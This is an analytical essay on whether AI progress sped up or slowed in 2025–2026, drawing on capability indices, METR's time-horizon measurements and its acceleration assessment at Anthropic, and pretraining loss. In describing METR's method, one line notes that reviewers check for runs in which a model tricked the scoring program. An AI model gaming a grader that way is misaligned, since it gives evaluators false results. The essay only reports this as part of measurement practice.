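Comparing a new model with the best one available a year earlier avoids most of this problem. On 7 August 2024, the record was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Exactly a year later, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher. In the year before August 2024, the record had risen by less than 4 points, from GPT-4's 126.2.

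Most of those 20 points had come by mid-December 2024, with o1. The remaining 7.3 took nearly eight months, a pace of about 11 points a year. The reasoning line rises faster, at 14 points a year, but the gap is mainly because o1 started almost 2 points above the line. When a model is well above the trend, its successor can look weak just because it falls back to the trend.

### The slope ratio

To test for acceleration, an analyst can split the trend into two periods and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The ratio is very unstable when the later period is short.

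Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview are a good example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the results for two possible breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubles the ratio. The later slope in the second row covers only two months, so the exact release date has an enormous effect. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 32 and the ratio would have fallen from about 3 to 2. (The article's author read a gain of 8 points off the chart, but a slope of 67.4 implies about 11, and the author suspected that the reading was off.)

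The ratio can also make a one-time jump look like a faster pace. Suppose a developer improves steadily by 14 points a year and then gains 6 extra points from one unusually large model. The slope measured from just before the jump is 50 points a year after two months and 20 after a year. The ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.4, although the underlying pace never changed. Only results from later models can show whether the gain was a one-time jump or the start of a new trend.

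Anthropic calculated its ratio from models that advanced its own frontier. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it wasn't included. This method is reasonable for tracking the best available model, but it means an ordinary release after a jump can't lower the ratio.

A developer's best model is often unreleased, so public scores may miss a recent acceleration. But including unreleased models can exaggerate the acceleration. If an analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of their training, the newest points sit too early on the chart. On a trend of 29 points a year, dating a model six weeks too early raises its score relative to the trend by more than 3 points.

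### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough use of a slope ratio so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and records of AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

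METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the project's staff agreed with the central estimate. They had reason to be cautious, because diminishing returns and progress's dependence on compute make a large acceleration surprising.

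The main public evidence is the growth of AECI scores. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the models and methods used.

| Analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |

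Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range for alternative choices and the figure for all developers. The 95% interval covers statistical error within one analysis, not the doubt about which analysis to use. At 1.1, the low end of that range, there would be almost no acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the ratio's rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to including newer, unreleased models. Three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They matter more than the small rise suggests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal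 models rule this out.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tested that story informally by redrawing METR's graph. With a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the later pace was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope started ten weeks later. So there may have been both a jump and a moderate acceleration, which would put the current pace somewhat below METR's central estimate. dprkay also warned that the error bars are so large that the whole pattern could be noise.

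METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

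Readers can't check the conclusion properly. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. His reason is plausible, but the public is left with a benchmark trend and METR's word that the redacted evidence points the same way. METR's word is more credible because it took no payment for the work, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticizing redactions could reduce that access.

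The estimate could be too high or too low. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so the gain in broader work may be smaller, and some of Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses that period as the baseline. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently, and that AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

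The ratio also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early-warning threshold for accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### What a faster 2026 says about 2025

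METR's comparison can't show whether progress slowed in 2025, because most of the year is part of the baseline. A ratio of 2 means that Anthropic later progressed twice as fast as it had on average from March 2024 to October 2025. It doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower in the summer of 2025 than in the summer of 2024.

Anthropic's own models are more informative about whether progress slowed in 2025. Its leading models improved along a nearly straight line until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with no visible dip in 2025. With only eight models, a mild slowdown could easily go unnoticed, but a stall like the one many commentators described in August 2025 would be hard to miss. METR measures the faster pace from October 2025, only two months later.

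*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread, offers a different explanation for the October break. In response to METR's findings, it argues that the public ECI contains two separate accelerations. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice, because OpenAI led it after the first change and Anthropic after the second. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be a delayed version of OpenAI's, caused by large-scale reinforcement learning rather than by AI assistance with research.

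If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, that would explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer. It also fits the public record, which was still slightly below Epoch AI's straight line at the end of August 2026. METR suggests other reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The catch-up explanation can be tested once Anthropic is in front. If its pace then stays at twice the old rate, the line for the whole field must bend upwards too. The unreleased models are early evidence that this may happen, but their scores come from Anthropic's index, not Epoch AI's.

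Neither explanation implies that progress slowed in 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the field kept up the faster pace that began in 2024, and Anthropic was late to reach it. If METR is right about the role of AI assistance, progress was starting to accelerate further as the year ended.

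## The length of tasks a model can complete

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work, a familiar unit, unlike ECI points, which have no meaning outside the index. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

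METR uses a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four main steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
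2. The model attempts each task six times, working through a scaffold. Reviewers check for runs in which it tricked the scoring program.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

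ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is α/β.

When GPT-5 launched, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points determine GPT-5's whole curve. By this formula, it should succeed on about 90% of attempts at nine-minute tasks, 66% at one-hour tasks and 26% at eight-hour tasks.

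A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

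If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. It grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four months.

### The record for 2025

METR measured the models of 2025 on two sets of tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks. Version 1.1, which replaced it in early 2026, has 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR published the estimates below with 95% confidence intervals, except those for o1 and GPT-5.2.

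| Model | Released | Original suite, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | — | about 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | — |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
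| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | — | about 350 |

The o1 figure comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). He described METR's chart in April 2026, so the figure is presumably from version 1.1. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Neither source gives an interval. Both figures postdate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made some version 1.1 estimates too high. GPT-5's horizon, for example, is now about three hours.

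On version 1.1, the best horizon grew about elevenfold in 13 months, from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo to 40 minutes for o1. It then grew about ninefold in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2. In both periods, it doubled about every four months. By this measure, progress in 2025 was about as fast as in 2024, which was a very fast year.

Shorter periods are much harder to judge. GPT-5 came out a little under four months after o3, and Opus 4.5 followed after almost exactly the same interval. On the original suite, the horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 from o3 to GPT-5 and then by 2.1 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, so progress seemed to speed up. On version 1.1, where the models were the same and only the tasks had changed, the factors were 1.8 and 1.5, so progress seemed to slow down.

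GPT-5 was a small improvement on the best earlier model. Its 50% horizon on the original suite was a quarter longer than the previous record, which Grok 4 had set four weeks before. That gain was still ahead of the old trend, since a horizon that doubles every seven months grows only about 10% in four weeks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was also a quarter longer, at 25 minutes against 20 for o3 and Claude Opus 4.

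### GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5

According to Epoch AI, the length of tasks a model could complete grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The table converts both figures to growth per year because the second step took less time. METR did not run GPT-3 on version 1.1, so the top right cell uses GPT-3's old horizon of about nine seconds.

| Step | Time taken | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
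|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 36-fold, or 3.6 times a year | about 23-fold, or 3.1 times a year |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 25-fold, or 3.8 times a year | 61-fold, or 5.5 times a year |

With the corrected estimates of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, the increase between the two models falls to about 45-fold, or a factor of 4.9 per year. On either task suite, task length grew at least as fast per year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Whether the total increase was larger depends on the suite.

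### From seven months to about four

METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed that the length of tasks models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and they depend on the starting date and the tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with original-suite figures for models before 2023 |
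| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which suggests that growth sped up. The ECI shows a similar acceleration from 2024. The size of the speed-up is less certain. For models since 2024, a doubling time of 109 days means tenfold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold.

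Version 1.1 gives a steeper trend because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this made little difference. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it considers natural when tasks are added without rigid selection rules. This is a reasonable way to improve a test, but it means that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because METR changed its tasks.

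Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by varying the human times in several ways. Systematic errors as large as the differences between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time did not change by more than 10% in any of the tests.

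An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating recent progress.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the models' results and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than progress from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve allows for this, and it predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than METR's did.

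METR's straight-line assumption gives the wrong task length for a model such as GPT-4, but the line on its chart still tracks ability well. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their own estimates of the models' general ability once they put both on the same scale, and they don't dispute the exponential growth. The flat stretch also lies below the horizons of the leading 2025 models, which ran from about one hour to six.

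### What Greenblatt and Cotra predicted

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written shortly after GPT-5 came out, researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the time horizon to judge the year's progress. He had thought much faster progress plausible because companies were greatly expanding RL and training bigger models. A horizon of eight hours by August would not have astonished him, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

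He calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress was therefore around 50% faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jump. He added that o3 might have brought a one-time gain, with growth since then closer to the old average. On the original suite, the rise from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of about 200 days, which is close to that average. On version 1.1, which was released later, the figure is about 140 days, which weakens the case for a one-time gain.

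Greenblatt expected the length of tasks models can complete to double around every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring it to two weeks around the start of 2028. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He revised both forecasts because a leap he had considered possible had not happened, but he still thought progress was fast.

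Ajeya Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. If the record kept doubling a little less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because the recent pace might have been faster, and she gave an 80% chance that the record would be below about 40 hours.

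In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours on version 1.1, according to Metavert, and in March it corrected the figure to about 12. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative after a few weeks. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

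### Too few long tasks

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to more than a year of progress if task length doubles every four months. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally.

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, so METR had few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops. Version 1.1 also has 82 tasks of under four minutes, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of its attempts at them, but *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that these results barely help distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

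The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated 29% of the lengths across the whole suite.

By February 2026 even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart at 16 hours or more and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 easily includes 16 hours. The time horizon therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview was a small improvement or the large one that Anthropic's own index recorded.

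GPT-5.2's estimate of 5.9 hours also falls inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than their separate intervals suggest, because both attempted the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. But the claim that the horizon doubled in two months depends on the size of the gap between them, which version 1.1 measured poorly at horizons that long.

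Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR had run out of hard enough tasks only because it asked for 50% success. The same tasks could still measure progress at 80% or 95%, and he thinks these models lack reliability. He is right that an 80% horizon can be measured for longer on the same tasks. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so switching to 80% would lower the figures without changing the trend much. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

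Longer tasks also raise a problem that better timing won't solve. Several people can divide up a month-long software project, but they can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test. Cotra suspects that many long projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might, with good planning and records, complete projects of almost any size. Its horizon would then rise sharply after a fairly small improvement in ability. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need.

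### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR addressed part of this problem with a new suite, which adds tasks far longer than those in version 1.1, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

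A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) means tenfold growth a year. It is almost the same as the 109 days that METR found on the original suite for models since 2024, and longer than the 89 days on version 1.1. Differences between the suites could hide a moderate change of pace, but there is no sign that a slower trend followed the fast growth of 2024 and 2025.

Greenblatt's forecast turned out too low. Starting from GPT-5's corrected three hours, a doubling time of 170 days gives about 15 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was already available by then, with a time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. That is also at the upper end of Cotra's January range, well above her median of 24 hours. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours still looks too high with less than a month of the year left. She went wrong in January by relying on the old trend, and in revising her forecast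 she may have given too much weight to one very noisy measurement.

The new suite also includes work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon in software therefore doesn't apply to every kind of week-long work.

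Ramez Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on work inside the company. He finds that the length of real tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Even if the exponential trend is right for self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, it may be a bad guide to messier work. METR gives a similar warning about its own measure, and found from the start that agents did worse on messier tasks.

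### The hypothesis that growth will level off

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does, and that progress might soon level off. They used 15 models that had set records on the original suite, the last being OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025.

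The simpler of the two versions they tried fits a single S-curve to the horizons. Its inflection point, where growth starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release.

The other version treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning. Both b and r follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Because the two parts multiply, reasoning can keep the horizon growing quickly as base models stop improving. Suppose better base models raise the horizon tenfold, then reasoning raises it another tenfold, and each stops improving after its tenfold gain. The horizon grows a hundredfold along a nearly exponential curve, then stays flat until someone invents a third technology.

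In the fitted model, the base curve passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out. The reasoning curve is projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

The explanation behind the model is plausible. The gains of 2025 owed much to RL and reasoning, and Epoch AI's analysis also finds a separate, faster trend for reasoning models. The statistical evidence for levelling off is much weaker. The single S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 30 minutes therefore adds 900 to the total before averaging, while missing GPT-4's by its entire five minutes adds only 25. As a result, the comparison mostly measures how close each curve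 passes to the last few models. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present levelling off as a credible alternative and do not claim to offer a rigorous forecast. METR had already rejected S-curves because, with data from only the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the scores can change the predicted ceiling enormously.

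Later results provide a better test of the single S-curve and show that it was wrong. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the original suite, so the curve implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the data, scored nearly five hours on the same suite, although its interval included three hours. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval on version 1.1 was 5.3 hours.

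The two-part model held up for longer because it predicted a later slowdown. At a doubling time of seven months, GPT-5's original horizon grows to about six hours by June 2026. If the base curve has nearly levelled off by then, the formula allows less than one more doubling, so the horizon should peak at around 12 hours. Opus 4.6, which came out four months before the predicted inflection point, already had a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate, and GPT-6 Astra later reached about 40. The change of tasks complicates the comparison, but moving from the original suite to version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. A similar shift in the new suite would be too small to explain the gap between the model's predictions and the measured horizons.

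Other tests also suggest that progress has not levelled off. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures separate time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the shorter estimate predicted. The Indian Express, citing METR's investigation, reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores have also grown faster since October 2025.

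These results refute the dates and ceilings in the fitted model, but not the idea that each way of improving AI models eventually stops producing gains. Mythos Preview may have been a much larger model, in which case the base curve had not levelled off. Ge and colleagues could also fit the same formula to the newer data and get a later inflection point. To make the new fit testable, they would have to say in advance the longest horizon it allows and what would count as a new technology.

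## Pretraining loss and where the gains of 2025 came from

Ge and colleagues had to infer the quality of base models from the results of finished ones. A more direct measure became public in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with a loss curve for the Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss levels that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better, but Kaplan thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

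Developers rarely release pretraining loss figures. These figures help settle whether pretraining had stopped improving by 2025, as many people believed, and if so, where that year's gains came from.

### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss. To calculate it, a developer runs the model over a body of text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

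L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.6 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.51 and 1.61, and their average is 0.94.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A log-perplexity of 0.913 is a perplexity of about 2.49, and 0.761 is about 2.14.

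This small difference applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.761 gives the actual text about four million times the probability that the model at 0.913 does. Better prediction also makes text easier to compress, because a program can give shorter codes to likelier tokens. A thousand tokens take about 1,317 bits at the higher loss and 1,098 at the lower one, about a sixth fewer.

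Developers use held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data so that a model can't score well by memorizing it.

Loss has some advantages over benchmarks. Each token is a small test with a graded result, so loss doesn't jump from failure to success as the result on a benchmark question does. Loss also works over a wide range of ability, whereas the tests of GPT-2's and GPT-3's time were largely saturated around GPT-4, according to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, since developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

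### Almost three flat years, then a steep fall

On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Except for GPT-4.5, at 0.876, later models barely improved on GPT-4. GPT-4o was at 0.904 in May 2024 and o3 at 0.902 in April 2025. Mowshowitz points out that even GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a loss close to GPT-4's.

Losses started falling again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. OpenAI now has models with losses below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

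Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the series, excluding OpenAI's internal model. They estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The earlier rate depends heavily on GPT-3.5, since most of the fall before 2026 came between that model and GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.01 in 25 months. The new rate is about thirty times that, though a ratio is not very meaningful when its denominator is so close to zero.

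By the autumn of 2024, headlines were already announcing that scaling was dead, according to Transformer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) said that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the large companies were turning to reasoning instead. Caputo was worried because lawmakers' rules mostly assumed that better models would come from larger pretraining.

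This belief was largely right for the models OpenAI released in 2025. Except for GPT-4.5, they were built on base models that predicted OpenAI's test text barely better than GPT-4 had in March 2023.

Raschka reads the same chart differently, holding that pretraining never plateaued and only drew less attention than RL. The chart supports him on GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026, but not on OpenAI's other releases of 2025. Part of the disagreement is over "plateau", which can mean that developers didn't get lower losses or that they couldn't have. OpenAI mostly didn't get them in 2025, but GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models show that lower losses were possible. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. That would show whether extra compute was reducing OpenAI's losses by less or OpenAI had only stopped adding compute.

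### Equal losses, unequal models

Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's combined index of benchmark results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, while the loss stayed the same. That is more than the public frontier gained in 2025 on Epoch AI's version of the index. The equal losses suggest that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model or one very close to it.

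GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Some of that gain may have come from post-training, which OpenAI had nine months to improve between the two models. Even if all of it came from pretraining, scaling up pretraining added less than o1's training and reasoning did.

Epoch AI's public index gives GPT-4o 128.8, GPT-4.5 137.6 and o1 142.7, which is the same order as on Anthropic's index, with similar gaps. The result therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic, a competitor, scoring OpenAI's models on its own index. The two indices share many benchmarks, so both could still be biased towards mathematics and code.

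Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is the informal name for an improved 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024.)

These three models also give a rough idea of how much of the gain came from reasoning. Neither 3.5 nor 3.6 had an extended thinking mode, so the 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came from better training after pretraining. Claude 3.7 introduced extended thinking and gained 7 more points in about the same time. Anthropic will have changed other things too, so the 7 points don't cleanly measure what thinking adds.

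Kaplan's comparison rules out better pretraining as the explanation for o1, but, like Epoch AI's analysis of the jump, it can't separate the effects of RL from those of longer reasoning.

Newport compared post-training with souping up a car. He was right that OpenAI had mostly stopped improving the underlying pretrained model, but on the AECI, post-training produced larger gains than GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run did. His complaint was that such gains appear mainly on benchmarks, and the AECI can't be used to test this because it is itself made of benchmarks.

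### How capability can rise while loss stays the same

Part of the explanation is that developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before RL begins, so RL can't change the figure.

RL changes which abilities a model uses. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of math problem in one attempt out of 50. It can already produce the right approach but rarely does, and RL makes that approach more likely. If the model then solves such problems in half of its attempts, its success rate is 25 times higher, even though it may have learned no new mathematics.

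Developers use "environment" to mean a set of automatically scored tasks plus the tools and the scoring program. Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

Longer reasoning helps in a different way. A model does a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, but writing out intermediate steps lets it spread a hard problem over thousands of tokens and return to steps that went wrong. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right on only 36% of attempts. If it learns to check its work and catches four out of five mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and it solves the problem on 82% of attempts.

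None of this would show up in the loss. The test uses the probability the model gives to the next token of existing text, and the model can't write a chain of thought first. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness of the measure, since reasoning has drastically increased capability.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a higher loss doesn't rule out a very capable model.

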